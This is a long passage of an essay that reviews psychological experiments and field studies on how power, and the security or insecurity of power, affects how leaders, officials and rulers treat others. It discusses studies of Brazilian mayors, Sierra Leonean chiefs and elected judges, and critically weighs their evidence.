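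According to Keltner and colleagues, people with little power also pay more attention to other people's interests. The nurse needs to know what the head of the ward wants, because she can make his life miserable. Fear may often make people harsh, as Herd expects, but it also gives the nurse a reason to pay attention to someone else, and a person nobody can hurt lacks that reason.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025) tested that theory on 1,712 results from 813 separate samples, 269,534 people in all, and found it well supported. Power was linked more strongly to the approach side of the theory, such as good moods and bold action, than to the inhibition side. It affected behaviour mainly through people's feelings and less through their attention or thinking.

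If power affects people mostly through their feelings, the effect may weaken as the elation of gaining power wears off. But habits people form while elated could last longer.

Disinhibited behaviour is not necessarily immoral. Someone who feels free to speak may interrupt colleagues or tell a bully to stop. The W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) reports that the research Sabey reviewed links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

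*Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024), a smaller meta-analysis of 261 results, found that power correlated about equally with welcome kinds of bold behaviour, such as voicing opinions and innovating (0.21), and unwelcome kinds, such as dishonesty and aggression (0.19). Its correlation with a group of behaviours that included helping and altruism was −0.07, which was not clearly different from zero. Wei and Jiao class helping as a form of inhibition, which is debatable because helping can take bold action, such as jumping into a river to save a child.

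They also found that feeling powerful predicted bold behaviour much better than holding a high position did. This may be partly because bold people tend to feel powerful whatever their position. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about predicting a ruler's conduct from the size of his army.

### Power as an amplifier

Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, explains the boldness of powerful people differently. She argues that power makes people more energetic in pursuing whatever goal is uppermost in their minds. That goal may come from their character, their job or the task in front of them, and it often has little to do with pleasure. Sabey told the W. P. Carey School of Business that power is like caffeine, because it strengthens what would normally be there. If so, a governor who starts having people flogged was probably inclined to cruelty before he took office.

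Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) provided some of the best-known evidence. They compared communally oriented people, who help because someone needs help, with exchange-oriented people, who keep track of favours and expect a return. In one experiment, students sat in a professor's office, some in the professor's chair and others in the visitor's. They then chose which exercises to do themselves and which to leave for another student. According to Guinote's summary of the research, power made exchange-oriented people more self-interested and communally oriented people more prosocial.

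Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) similarly found that the effect of power depended on moral identity, which is how much being a moral person matters to someone's self-image. Power made people with a weak moral identity more self-interested, but not those with a strong one.

In *Out of Control!?*, Joosten, van Dijke and colleagues (2015) tested how power and tiredness together affect helping. They measured the moral identity of 84 Belgian students, most of them women. A day later, they had the students recall either having power or being under someone else's power, and gave some of them a task meant to use up their self-control. Among students who had recalled having power, the tiring task reduced helping mainly in those with a weak moral identity. The researchers suggest that people may need some power before they feel they can get away with not helping.

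A sample of 84 people is far too small to establish an effect that depends on power, tiredness and character together, and other laboratories have had trouble reproducing the effects of such tiring tasks. But the same pattern appeared in a follow-up study of employees, in which colleagues reported how helpful each employee was. The researchers also measured character before they gave anyone a feeling of power, which helps to show whether power changed people or brought out the character they already had.

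Even if most people have a little goodwill, power won't make them favor others more if it amplifies all their aims equally. The weight a person gives to someone else's gain, *a*, is relative to the weight he gives to his own. If power makes him pursue all his aims twice as hard, *a* stays the same, so he will make the same choices between himself and others, only with more energy.

Power might even lower *a*, because powerful people seem to concentrate on their main aim and neglect other things. Mario Weick and Guinote (2010) asked students to predict when they would hand in their coursework. Students who had been making decisions that they thought would affect other students were more likely to underestimate how long it would take, because they focused so narrowly on finishing that they overlooked what might get in the way.

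A person who cares about strangers a thousandth as much as about himself is unlikely to think of them first, and power leads people to neglect minor aims such as helping them. Guinote describes the same problem in business, where managers in 15 countries named growth as their most important goal, and managers often overlook what their employees need.

The right task can push people the other way. In research by Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2003), power made people more benevolent when the task was about helping, and more selfish when the task drew attention to what they could gain. So a ruler with weak goodwill might still be generous while visiting a hospital. But a secure ruler largely chooses which problems he looks at, and he may prefer projects that benefit himself, such as a new palace.

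### Leaders who could take more

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues gave students real control over other students' pay, using a method that Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had introduced in 2015. Each leader had either one follower or three, and chose from a short list of ways to pay everyone. By default, the leader got €11 and each follower got €9.50. The leader could give up €0.50 so that each follower gained €1, which left them all with €10.50. The leader could also take an extra €2.50, which cost the followers €3 in total.

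About half the leaders had a fourth option: to take an extra €7.50 at a total cost to their followers of €9. A leader with a single follower could therefore end up with €18.50 and leave the other student €0.50.

Of the 76 leaders with three options, 19 chose to take money from their followers. Of the 73 leaders with four options, 37 did, and 16 of them took the larger amount. Extra room to do harm roughly doubled the share of leaders who took money, from 25% to 51%.

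Some of these leaders were probably already willing to take €7.50 from a stranger but did not think €2.50 was worth it, so seeing a fourth option probably did not make them worse people. Taking €2.50 may also have looked more acceptable beside a worse option, much as keeping all their own money looked more acceptable to List's students once they could also take the stranger's. But the share of leaders who took €2.50 rose only from 25% to 29%, so this was probably not the main reason.

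Most leaders with three options behaved better than a little goodwill would explain. Under the simple rule, a leader with one follower should take the extra €2.50 if his *a* is below 0.75, and few people care that much about a stranger. Yet only 10 of the 42 leaders in this position took it. The others seem to have had some idea of what was fair.

The number of followers made no clear difference to how much leaders took. But leaders with three followers did worse than leaders with one on a test of moral reasoning, paying less attention to justice and the common good. One dilemma in the test was whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose. The leaders with three followers also tended to sit in larger groups, which might have affected their answers.

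The fourth option's effect is not very robust either. Giurge and colleagues left out 14 leaders whose groups were too small to keep everyone anonymous. With those leaders included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspect that leaders may take less when they can tell who their followers are.

In a game run by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders took more at their followers' expense when they had either more followers or more options. Leaders who were honest to begin with took less at first, but power still led them to take more as the game went on. This is hard to explain if power only reveals character. It looks more like a change for the worse, although nobody knows whether it would last beyond the game.

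### Whether powerful people stop noticing others

In 2006, Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. People who had just recalled having power were more likely than those who had recalled being powerless to draw it so that it looked right from their own perspective but backwards to anyone facing them. The experiment became a popular illustration of the claim that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view.

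The claim now looks too simple. A person who draws the letter so that it reads correctly to himself has not considered the observer's view, but he might easily have done so if asked. Guinote reports that powerful people were worse at recognising emotions in several studies, while another study had contrasting results. Evidence about how accurately they judge others is also mixed. They are often more accurate than powerless people about qualities that matter for the task, but they tend to do worse in studies where people interact.

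How much attention powerful people pay to others seems to depend on their goals. Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park (2006) put participants in charge of simulated organisations, and the participants paid more attention to their subordinates when the organisation was centred on people than when it was centred on products. A ruler may therefore understand his generals very well, because he needs them, and know almost nothing about a village that produces nothing he wants.

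Understanding people is also different from caring about them, since a torturer has to know what frightens his victim. Guinote cites research by Gerben van Kleef and colleagues (2008) in which power reduced people's concern for others' suffering. This is more direct evidence against the power claim than the backwards-letter finding, because it suggests that power can lower *a* itself, at least briefly.

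### With an audience and without one

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 14,871 people whom researchers had made to feel either powerful or powerless. It found no reliable overall difference in how prosocially the two groups behaved. The result was similar in Eastern and Western countries, and for helping, donating and cooperating.

Zhu and colleagues found a difference between public and private behaviour. In 10 results where other people could see what someone did, those who felt powerful were more prosocial than those who felt powerless (g = 0.75). This effect is large. If behaviour followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the powerful group would behave more prosocially than one from the powerless group about 70% of the time.

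In 13 results where nobody could see what participants did, the powerful group was less prosocial, with a g of −0.37, so the figure would be about 40%. The 95% interval runs from −0.76 to 0.02, so it just includes the possibility that power makes no difference in private. The other 83 results, from experiments that did not make clear whether anyone could see, averaged close to zero.

Taken at face value, these findings suggest that powerful people care more than others about impressing an audience and are, if anything, less helpful when no one is watching. Richer people showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. The pattern would be bad for people whose ruler could hide how he treated them.

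These figures are less reliable than they look, however. The ten public results seem to come from only three research teams. Zhu and colleagues appear to have counted two experiments twice, once from a thesis and once from an article, which accounts for four of the ten results. The paired entries have identical group sizes and proportions of women. One of these experiments has a g of 0.94 in the first entry and 1.89 in the second. The remaining six results still average about 0.62, so double counting does not explain the whole effect.

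But the audience may not explain this generosity either, because in five of the ten public results, the request for help also appealed to the helper's own interests. Across all the studies, powerful people responded well to such appeals (g = 0.72), so some of the apparent generosity in public may have been a response to the offer of something in return.

For five of the thirteen private results, the table gives a negative effect with an interval that fits a positive one, such as an effect of −0.86 with an interval from 0.40 to 1.32. This is impossible, because an estimate has to lie inside its own interval. Several other entries in the table have the same error.

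Zhu and colleagues may have reversed some signs so that a negative number always meant less prosocial behaviour, but forgotten to reverse the intervals. In that case, their conclusion stands. If the signs are wrong instead, a simple average of the thirteen private results changes from −0.41 to 0.14, and power no longer seems to make people less helpful in private.

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, found that an audience affected people who wanted power, which is different from having it. They showed 70 Chinese students film scenes of prison guards punishing and humiliating prisoners, and found that the scenes made them want power more. Another 70 watched a nature documentary. Each student then received 10 yuan and could give some to a girl from a poor family who had been in a car accident.

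The prison film made students give more when the experimenter wrote down each gift. Those who had seen it gave 5.71 yuan on average, compared with 3.60 for the others. When students put their gifts in a sealed envelope, the averages were 2.91 and 3.14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, give a more hopeful picture. They separate power from status, the respect others have for someone. An official who stamps visas has power but little status, while a retired surgeon may have the reverse. Since people can gain status by being generous in public, Hadar and colleagues studied good deeds that would not improve a person's status and might harm it.

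In experiments with 824 people, those in powerful roles were more likely than those in high-status roles to help someone or prevent harm when doing so would hurt their reputation. In another study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave more in an anonymous dictator game, while those who felt they had more status gave less. On Twitter, users with higher status were slower to speak up for others.

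The dictator game result is the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found for private behaviour. But Hadar and colleagues did not assign people to feel powerful in that game, so those who felt powerful may have been more generous to begin with. The experiments with assigned roles are stronger evidence. They suggest that worry about losing other people's respect can stop people from doing good, and that power can free them from that worry. A ruler who does not care what people think of him can protect a hated minority, but he can also persecute a popular one.

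### From a student manager to a ruler

Most of these experiments used a very weak form of power. Students who write about a time when they had power over someone may remember babysitting or captaining a football team, but remembering it doesn't give them control over anyone in the laboratory. People who are only thinking about power may behave differently from people whom someone really has to obey.

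Students with assigned roles have a little more power. *When those who know do share* (Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg, 2019) describes an experiment in which some students became construction managers and others became workers who would build a puzzle on their instructions. The managers' evaluations would decide how to divide 15 tickets in a lottery for a €50 online bookshop voucher.

Scholl and colleagues expected managers to keep useful information to themselves for selfish reasons. Their first three experiments largely supported their predictions. They then ran two larger ones, and across all five, with 1,305 people, found little or no evidence that power made people share less. If they had stopped after the third experiment, they would probably have published a finding that power makes people selfish. Other researchers may have stopped after a few small experiments and published that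 finding.

Both methods may also let participants guess what behaviour the experimenter expects. Giurge and colleagues point out that someone who has just written about being in charge, or been given the title of manager, may simply act as he thinks a boss would. They avoided this problem by not telling leaders that some of them had more power than others.

Many experiments, including those that Zhu and colleagues pooled, also compare powerful people with powerless people. A difference between the two groups could arise because power changes people or because powerlessness does. Testing the claim about power requires a third group of people who neither give orders nor take them, since the question is whether a ruler would have treated others better as a private citizen.

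Some effects of power probably take longer to develop than an experiment lasts. Sturm and Antonakis write in *Interpersonal Power* (2015) that having power usually makes people feel entitled, though the consequences are not always bad. A man who has given orders for twenty years can easily believe that he deserves to give them, and Guinote notes that people who feel deserving do not always realize they are being unfair.

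A powerful person's sense of responsibility may also grow with time. A ruler might come to feel that his subjects' troubles are his own, whereas a student will probably never see his puzzle builders again. Short experiments with strangers miss this effect too, so they may not always make power look more harmless than it is.

In a few experiments, people can respond to how a power holder treats them, as a ruler's subjects do every day. Guinote describes a dictator game by Burak Oc and colleagues (2015) that lasted several rounds and let recipients respond to what they received. Power made dictators more selfish. They divided the money more fairly when recipients told them frankly what they thought, and took more for themselves when recipients were compliant. A ruler whose subjects are afraid to complain may meet with compliance for decades, far longer than the students in this game did.

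## Whether secure power is used better than threatened power

Herd's claim about power implies that among people who already have power, those who cannot lose it will treat others better than those who can. Scheepers and colleagues found that insecure power put student designers under strain, but did not test how it affected the way they treated an assistant. Other psychologists have measured how leaders with insecure power treat the people under them.

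### Leaders who might lose their place

Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, ran five experiments on what leaders do when their own interests conflict with their group's. Maner and Case (2016) describe the procedure in *Dominance and Prestige*. Leaders directed a small group, evaluated its members, and used those evaluations to decide how to distribute payment. Some leaders learned that their position was fixed, and others that the roles might change depending on how everyone performed. In a third condition, there was no leader, and all members had equal authority and pay.

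Everyone also answered questions about what they wanted from high rank. People who agreed with statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going" scored high on dominance motivation. Another set of statements measured the wish for respect and admiration. The two motives often occur together, so the researchers estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant.

In one experiment, the experimenter mentioned that one group member was especially good at the task, building a puzzle. The leader then chose who would give instructions, who would build, and who would hold the stopwatch. When leaders high in dominance motivation could lose their position, they tended to give the skilled member the stopwatch. In another experiment, one person supposedly had to leave because too many had turned up. The same kind of leader tended to send away the skilled member and keep someone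 the experimenter had described as inept. In a third, leaders had clues that would help the group, and these leaders kept most of the best clues to themselves.

Leaders high in dominance motivation did none of this when their position was fixed. Most leaders served the group whether or not their position was secure.

A skilled subordinate helps the group but may replace its leader. Harming the group to stay in charge is a poor strategy for a leader who wants to be admired, because people would think less of him. But a leader who mainly wants to give orders would lose what he values if the subordinate took over, so he has a reason to get rid of the subordinate. Xenophon's Hiero had the same reason to get rid of clever men.

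Maner and Mead also told some leaders that their group was competing against another one. Leaders high in dominance motivation then stopped holding the skilled member back, and saw that person less as a threat and more as an ally. Herd's good circumstances would remove the rivalry within the group that led these leaders to hold able people back, but also the outside competition that led them to stop. That should not harm able subordinates as long as the leader still has some use for them.

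Maner and his colleagues found the same pattern with other tactics. Leaders high in dominance motivation whose power was insecure limited how many messages a talented subordinate could exchange with the others, or put that person alone in a room. They gave a difficult maths task to a student of English literature and creative writing. In one experiment, they placed their chair about 5 inches from the skilled person's, compared with about 25 inches in groups of equals. Maner and Case conclude that unstable power may corrupt people more than absolute power does.

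### What the secure leaders had to gain

These experiments are the most favourable to Herd, because they varied how secure leaders were and measured what they did to other people. But they tested a narrow kind of misconduct, taking influence away from a skilled subordinate. This can protect a leader's position when it is at risk, but when the position is safe it only makes the group do worse. If leaders stop doing it once they are secure, that doesn't show that security has made them better people.

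Testing whether secure leaders have more goodwill requires letting them gain something at their followers' expense. Giurge and colleagues did this, and about half of the leaders with the most options took money from their followers, even though nobody was competing for their position.

*Cheating at the Top* also found that people with dominant personalities sought more than their share of personal advantages even without competition, and that dominance explained dishonesty more consistently than power did. Its explanation is that such people may want power partly for the resources and freedom from constraint it brings. Security should therefore stop them from sabotaging rivals, but they might still take more than their share.

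The secure leaders passed on clues about as freely as people in groups without a leader. The experiments therefore suggest that security can remove a harmful effect of power, but not that secure power makes people better than they would have been without power.

Security may also make leaders less cautious. Maner and colleagues (2007) had people play a game in which they inflated a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it burst. Leaders who wanted high rank played cautiously if they might lose their position. Secure leaders took more risks, whatever their motives. But other researchers have found that insecurity makes powerful people take more risks. If secure rulers do take more risks, they could harm their subjects even while wishing them well.

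The main effect may also be weaker than reported. Maner and Case describe twelve experiments on the treatment of skilled subordinates, all from their own research group, and all twelve came out largely as predicted. If the effect is real and each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting it, the usual standard for a well-designed study, the chance that all twelve would succeed is only about 7%. The result could be due to luck or unusually sensitive experiments, but some failures may also have gone unpublished. Replications by other laboratories, with more participants, would be more convincing than another success from the same group.

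### Taking what one can before it is gone

A leader who expects to lose power has another reason to behave badly, because he may not get another chance to enjoy its benefits. Wisse, Rus and colleagues tested this with two field studies and an experiment in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it* (2019).

In the first study, 159 Dutch supervisors rated how much they feared that their subordinates would undermine them, resist their directives or try to take their position. One subordinate of each supervisor rated how often the supervisor did self-serving things, such as taking credit for other people's work. More fearful supervisors were rated as more self-serving, with a correlation of 0.28. In the second study, employees in 56 teams rated their supervisor, and the correlation was 0.41. The link was clear only in those teams whose members described their workplace as highly competitive.

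These correlations could also arise because selfish bosses have more to fear. A boss who takes credit for his employees' work gives them a good reason to want him gone, and Hiero said he could not give up power because of what he had already done with it. Sturm and Antonakis similarly complain that much of the fieldwork on power does not rule out that corrupt people seek power in the first place.

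The experiment avoided that problem by assigning fear at random. Wisse and colleagues asked 387 American supervisors to imagine being the marketing director of a large company, in charge of 17 employees. Some read that the employees supported them, and others read that the employees were sabotaging them and wanted their job. The threatened supervisors said they would act more selfishly, averaging 2.75 compared with 2.34 for the supported ones, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. Fear made a clear difference when the imaginary company was highly competitive, but not when it was uncompetitive.

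This fits Herd's view that rivalry is a large part of what makes circumstances bad. But the threatening story also described disloyal employees who neglected their work. A manager might not want to share a bonus with such people even if he could never lose his job. The supervisors, who were paid a dollar, also only predicted what they would do.

Wisse and colleagues cite supporting evidence from an earlier experiment by Georgesen and Harris (2006), in which leaders gave themselves more money at a subordinate's expense when their power was threatened and they had a bad impression of the subordinate. Marlon Mooijman and colleagues (2019) also found that people with unstable power trusted others less than people with stable power did, which is how Hobbes expected anyone with something to lose to behave.

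An insecure leader can also protect himself by making his followers afraid of something else. *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (Barclay and Benard, 2013) studied this in a game with real money. In the first experiment, 66 people played 20 rounds in groups of three. One player in each group held a privileged position and received 80 lab dollars at the start of a round, while the others received 50. Players could pay into a common fund, which benefited everyone and lowered the risk that the whole group would lose its earnings. They could also spend money competing for the privileged position.

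At the start of a round, players saw an announced figure for the risk instead of the true one. Any player could move the figure by 5 percentage points for each lab dollar they paid. Players generally paid to make the danger look greater, and those in the privileged position paid more than the others. This worked, because players who thought the group was in danger put more into the fund and competed less for the position. A second experiment showed that competition for the position, and not just holding it, encouraged the exaggeration.

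Security would remove this reason for frightening people, but a ruler might still invent a danger to make his subjects work harder.

### Groups with total control

One experiment compared total power with partial power, though it gave the power to groups, not individuals. Sachdev and Bourhis (1985), in *Social categorization and power differentials in group relations*, assigned 200 Canadian students to two groups by tossing a coin. The students decided how many course credits to give to anonymous members of each group, but could not give any to themselves. An extra credit would excuse a student from writing an essay. *Power and Status in Majority-Minority Relations*, Sachdev's doctoral thesis (1985), gives a fuller account.

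In some sessions, the two groups' decisions counted equally. In others, they counted for 70% and 30% of the result, or one group decided everything. A scale from −12 to 12 measured how strongly the students' choices favoured their own group over some other aim.

| Group's share of control | Favouring own group over treating both equally | Favouring own group over giving out the most credits in total | Widening own group's lead, even if its members got fewer credits |
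|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Groups with total control were less biased than groups with 70% control, but the difference was statistically reliable only on the first measure. Sachdev suggests that complete power may have brought out some *noblesse oblige*, the feeling that the privileged should be generous. *Taming the Lion* (2018), a paper on power and aggression, cites the experiment as evidence that great power can sometimes prevent abuse.

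But groups with total control were about as biased as groups with half, and more biased than groups with none. *Social power*, a review by Brauer and Bourhis (2006), also found that members of powerful groups favour their own side more than members of powerless groups do.

A group with total control showed more restraint, but the weaker group may not have benefited, because the controlling group's choices counted in full. On the first measure, a group with 70% of the control had a bias of 5.6, which contributes 3.9 to the result after weighting. The weaker group's bias of 2.5 in its own favour reduces this by about 0.8, leaving 3.1. A group with total control had a bias of 3.3, with nothing to offset it. These scores are not numbers of credits, so the comparison is only rough, but the weaker group seems to have done about equally badly in both cases.

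The last column of the table is the most worrying for Herd. Students whose group controlled everything were still somewhat willing to give their own members fewer credits to put the other group further behind, so total control did not remove the wish to stay ahead. These students were also happier about belonging to their group than students in equal groups were, but they were no fairer.

The experiment varied how much power a group had, but no group could lose its share in any session, so fear of an overthrow does not explain why the groups with 70% behaved worse. Groups with only half the control were less biased, even though they had more reason to make up for the credits they expected the other group to give its own members. That motive therefore probably doesn't explain the greater bias of the groups with 70%.

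Sachdev also describes two experiments by the psychologist Ng that bear on accountability. In one, published in 1982, schoolboys were going to compete at quoits, a ring-throwing game, for the chance to play a football video game. One team decided how to divide the quoits between the two sides. Some of the teams given this decision had the final say, while others could lose their chance to play if the opposing team rejected the division. Teams whose decision was final favoured themselves more.

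Ng called those teams' power secure, but it was also unaccountable, because the other side could not refuse or punish an unfair division. One would expect this result if power does harm mainly because nobody can stop it. However, Ng's 1981 experiment had the opposite result, in that people who had sole control discriminated less than those who shared it. Sachdev thinks this may be because the earlier experiment encouraged the groups to cooperate.

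### Power without confidence or respect

Powerful people may feel threatened even when nobody is trying to replace them. In *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*, Fast and Chen (2009) found in four studies that people with power were more aggressive if they felt incompetent at what their power required of them. The pattern appeared among people with power at work, people who recalled having power, and people given a powerful role in the laboratory. In two of the studies, raising participants' sense of their own worth eliminated the aggression.

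Bosses who feel inadequate in these studies may fear losing their jobs, but Fast and Chen think they are mostly defending their opinion of themselves. If they are right, a job for life would not stop these bosses from feeling inadequate, and might prolong the feeling.

A lack of respect has a similar effect. Nathanael Fast and colleagues (2012) gave people roles that differed in how much control and respect they carried, and let them choose tasks for a partner. People with control but little respect chose more demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog, than people in any other role. Many petty officials also have control but little respect. Their jobs are permanent, but the people queuing to see them resent them.

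*Taming the Lion* examined why studies often find no overall link between power and aggression. In a survey of 100 people, mostly students at the University of Kent, those who felt more powerful also had higher self-esteem, and people with higher self-esteem were less aggressive. Among people with equal self-esteem, those who scored one point higher on a seven-point power scale scored, on average, 0.35 points higher on a six-point aggression scale. Without adjusting for self-esteem, the difference was 0.12 points, which could easily be due to chance.

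One interpretation is that power encourages aggression but also makes people feel valued, which discourages it, so the two effects roughly cancel out. If so, rulers who feel respected would be less aggressive than those who do not. But the survey measured everything at the same time, so the causation may run the other way, with people feeling powerful because they push others around.

Being used to power may also matter. Peter Strelan, Mario Weick and Milica Vasiljevic (2014) gave people a brief feeling of power, for example by having them remember a time when they had power or stand in a powerful pose. This made people who usually felt powerless more vengeful, and people who were used to feeling powerful less so.

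Herd expects long experience of power to make people milder, and this result fits that. It would also explain why someone who has just seized power might be more dangerous than someone who grew up with it. But the researchers did not make anyone accustomed to power, and people who usually feel powerful may differ from others in temperament or upbringing. Powerful poses are also a doubtful method, since larger studies have failed to reproduce some of their best-known effects.

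### The threats that security removes

Security most directly removes the threat of losing power. A ruler who expects to stay in power has no reason to hold back able subordinates or grab what he can before he goes. But he has to believe that he is safe, and a ruler who has spent twenty years looking for plots may keep looking for them after the danger has passed.

Security does much less to relieve a feeling of incompetence. A secure ruler has time to learn his job and need not worry that one bad harvest will end his career, but he can still see that the harvest was bad and that someone else might have managed it better. Flatterers could raise his sense of worth, as Fast and Chen did with their participants, but he would then have a new reason to resent anyone who told him the truth.

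Respect is even harder to secure, because people have to give it freely. Subjects who must bow to a ruler can still despise him, and he may know it. If they cannot remove him, mockery may be the only way left to hurt him. The studies of power without respect suggest he might then become crueller, even though he is in no danger.

The wish for respect can also make leaders behave well. In Maner and Mead's experiments, leaders who wanted admiration supported their most talented subordinates even when those subordinates might replace them. A secure ruler may therefore try to deserve respect if he believes he can earn it, or settle for being feared if he has given up hope of it. How he gained power could affect which he does.

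### Security without accountability

The leaders with fixed positions in these experiments were secure but still accountable. They knew the experimenter had given them their role and would see what they did with it. Most probably wanted to look reasonable to a researcher at their own university. Their good behaviour might have depended on this accountability as much as on their security.

A better experiment would vary security and accountability separately. Half the leaders would keep their position whatever happened, and the other half might lose it. Within each half, some leaders would know that others could identify and correct their choices, and the rest would know that nobody could. A comparison group would neither give orders nor take them.

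An experiment could hide leaders' choices from the experimenter by having a computer change some decisions at random, as in Abbink and Sadrieh's money-burning game, and record only the results. Nobody could then tell whether a particular leader had cheated a particular subordinate, but the researcher could still compare group averages. The subordinates would have to be real people, and the leaders would need chances to profit at their expense, to help them at almost no cost to themselves, and to humiliate them for no gain. The researcher would also need to measure the leaders' dispositions beforehand.

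The results would help show whether fear or impunity is the main reason power does harm. Security may also improve only leaders who still have to answer to someone, in which case the existing experiments would look encouraging but be misleading about an absolute ruler.

Testing that last possibility would take many people. If security improved accountable leaders by 0.3 standard deviations and did nothing for unaccountable ones, a researcher would need about 350 leaders in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in total, plus their subordinates, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The stakes would still have to be low enough for an ethics committee to approve, and the leaders would know from the start that their power would end with the experiment.

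## What officials and rulers do when they cannot be removed

Voters can remove some officials but not others who do the same job. Comparing the two groups shows how people use power over several years, when real money and prison sentences depend on it. Nobody assigned these jobs at random, so the comparisons show cause and effect less clearly than experiments with student leaders do, but they resemble government much more closely.

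### Mayors in their last term

Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so only those in their first term can seek re-election. In 2003, the federal government began auditing how towns chosen by lottery had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports on 476 municipalities to add up the money lost to theft, rigged contracts and inflated bills. Itapetinga, for example, announced a school lunch contract an hour before bids were due, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother applied in time.

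Second-term mayors could not run again. Their towns lost 7.4% of the audited money to corruption, compared with 5.5% in towns with first-term mayors. After adjusting for differences between the towns and between the mayors, Ferraz and Finan estimate that first-term mayors stole 27% less.

The gap between first-term and second-term mayors remained when the researchers compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who later won re-election. It also remained when they compared towns where the previous mayor had narrowly won with towns where he had narrowly lost. These comparisons make it less likely that second-term mayors stole more just because people who win twice are more skilled at politics, and so at stealing. The researchers could not rule out that mayors learn to steal over time, which would count against Herd's hope that rulers improve. But first-term and second-term mayors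 differed little in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, and learning alone would not explain that.

Mayors had reason to fear voters. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006) estimated that audits published before an election cut the sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%, and by more where there was a local radio station.

These results suggest that mayors behave worse when fewer people can punish them. They are weaker evidence against the idea that secure power makes people better, because a second-term mayor is about to lose his job. Few of these mayors return to office, so they may steal because it is their last chance. The supervisors who feared losing their positions may have acted for the same reason. A mayor who answered to nobody and expected to stay for life would be a better test.

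### Chiefs who rule for life

The paramount chiefs of Sierra Leone hold office for life. They raise taxes, settle disputes and control who may use land. When the British set up the system in 1896, they recognised certain ruling families in each chieftaincy, and only members of those families may become chief. When a chief dies, a council of local notables elects the next one. Some chieftaincies have only one or two ruling families and others have many, often because of historical accidents such as how many leaders a war party had or whether a chief had a son.

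For *Chiefs*, Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2013) interviewed elders in all 149 chieftaincies to count the ruling families in each. They expected a chief with many rival families to govern better, because his own family would need allies to keep the chieftaincy. In chieftaincies with more families, people were healthier as children, better educated and more likely to work outside farming. Moving from the quarter of chieftaincies with the fewest families (about two) to the quarter with the most (about eight) was associated with a 7 percentage point rise in literacy, from a base of only 37%.

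The number of families was unrelated to how prosperous a chieftaincy was in the 1890s, so rich places had probably not just produced more of them. The researchers think land is part of the explanation. Chiefs with few rivals had more power to decide whether people, especially those born elsewhere, could farm or sell a plot. Farmers have little reason to plant trees on land that a chief may give to a relative.

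This study is closer to the power claim than the Brazilian one, because every chief serves for life. Chiefs differ in how secure their family's hold on the office is and how many people they have to satisfy. People fared worst under the chiefs with the fewest rivals, the opposite of what we would expect if rivalry made rulers bad. Herd could answer that losing an election to another family is a mild danger compared with a coup, and that mild rivalry may do good even if deadly rivalry does harm. The study also measures how people fared, which depends on much besides how a chief treats them.

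Villagers under chiefs with few rivals respected the chief's authority more and went to more community meetings. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is because people who depend on a chief's favours have good reason to support him and because powerful chiefs had taken over the village groups that might have criticised them. One chief, asked whether he could influence how people voted, said that "if I say left they go left". A secure ruler would therefore see many signs of his subjects' approval whether or not he deserved it.

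### Judges before an election

Having to please voters can also make officials treat people worse. Superior court judges in Washington State face election every four years. In a national survey that ran for decades, 83% of Americans said their local courts were not harsh enough on criminals. A judge who wants to keep his seat therefore has a reason to give longer sentences when voters are paying attention.

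Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, examined 18,447 cases of murder, rape, robbery and assault before 265 judges. Sentences were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning. The average sentence was 67 months, so a man convicted shortly before an election might spend about six months longer in prison than one convicted of the same crime three years earlier. Judges were also 50% more likely to exceed the range recommended by state guidelines at the end of the cycle.

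Judges who were about to retire showed no such pattern. It was also absent from sentences for less serious crimes, which newspapers seldom report, and from sentences in neighbouring Oregon, where elections follow a different calendar. The elections therefore probably caused the harshness.

The pattern is less common than it once seemed. *Rules Versus Norms* (Dippel and Poyker, 2021) used sentencing records from ten states and found clear cycles only in Washington, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, the three that earlier researchers had already studied. The best predictor of these cycles was whether challengers usually ran against sitting judges. Where nobody ran against them, judges had little to fear and sentenced much the same way all the time.

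Among officials, the judges are the best evidence for Herd's view that threat distorts conduct. The retiring judges did not face re-election, and they did not change their decisions to please voters. But an appeals court could still overturn those decisions, so the judges were accountable as well as secure, like the lecturer whose marks a colleague can change. The judges also show a limit of accountability to voters, because officials who depend on voters will try to please them, and in Washington people in prison for a felony cannot vote.

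### Why a secure ruler may plunder less

The strongest argument that security restrains rulers comes from the economist Mancur Olson, and it assumes that they have no goodwill. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) begins with a puzzle from China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yuxiang taxed his people heavily and kept much of the money, but they apparently preferred him to bandits such as White Wolf, who robbed a place and moved on.

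Olson argued that a bandit who stays in one place has a reason to leave people something. Farmers who expect to lose everything will stop planting, which leaves nothing to steal. If the bandit takes only part of each harvest and keeps other thieves away, the farmers will work and save, and he will collect more in the long run. He may even build roads, because richer subjects pay more tax. Olson called him a "stationary bandit" and thought that most governments began this way.

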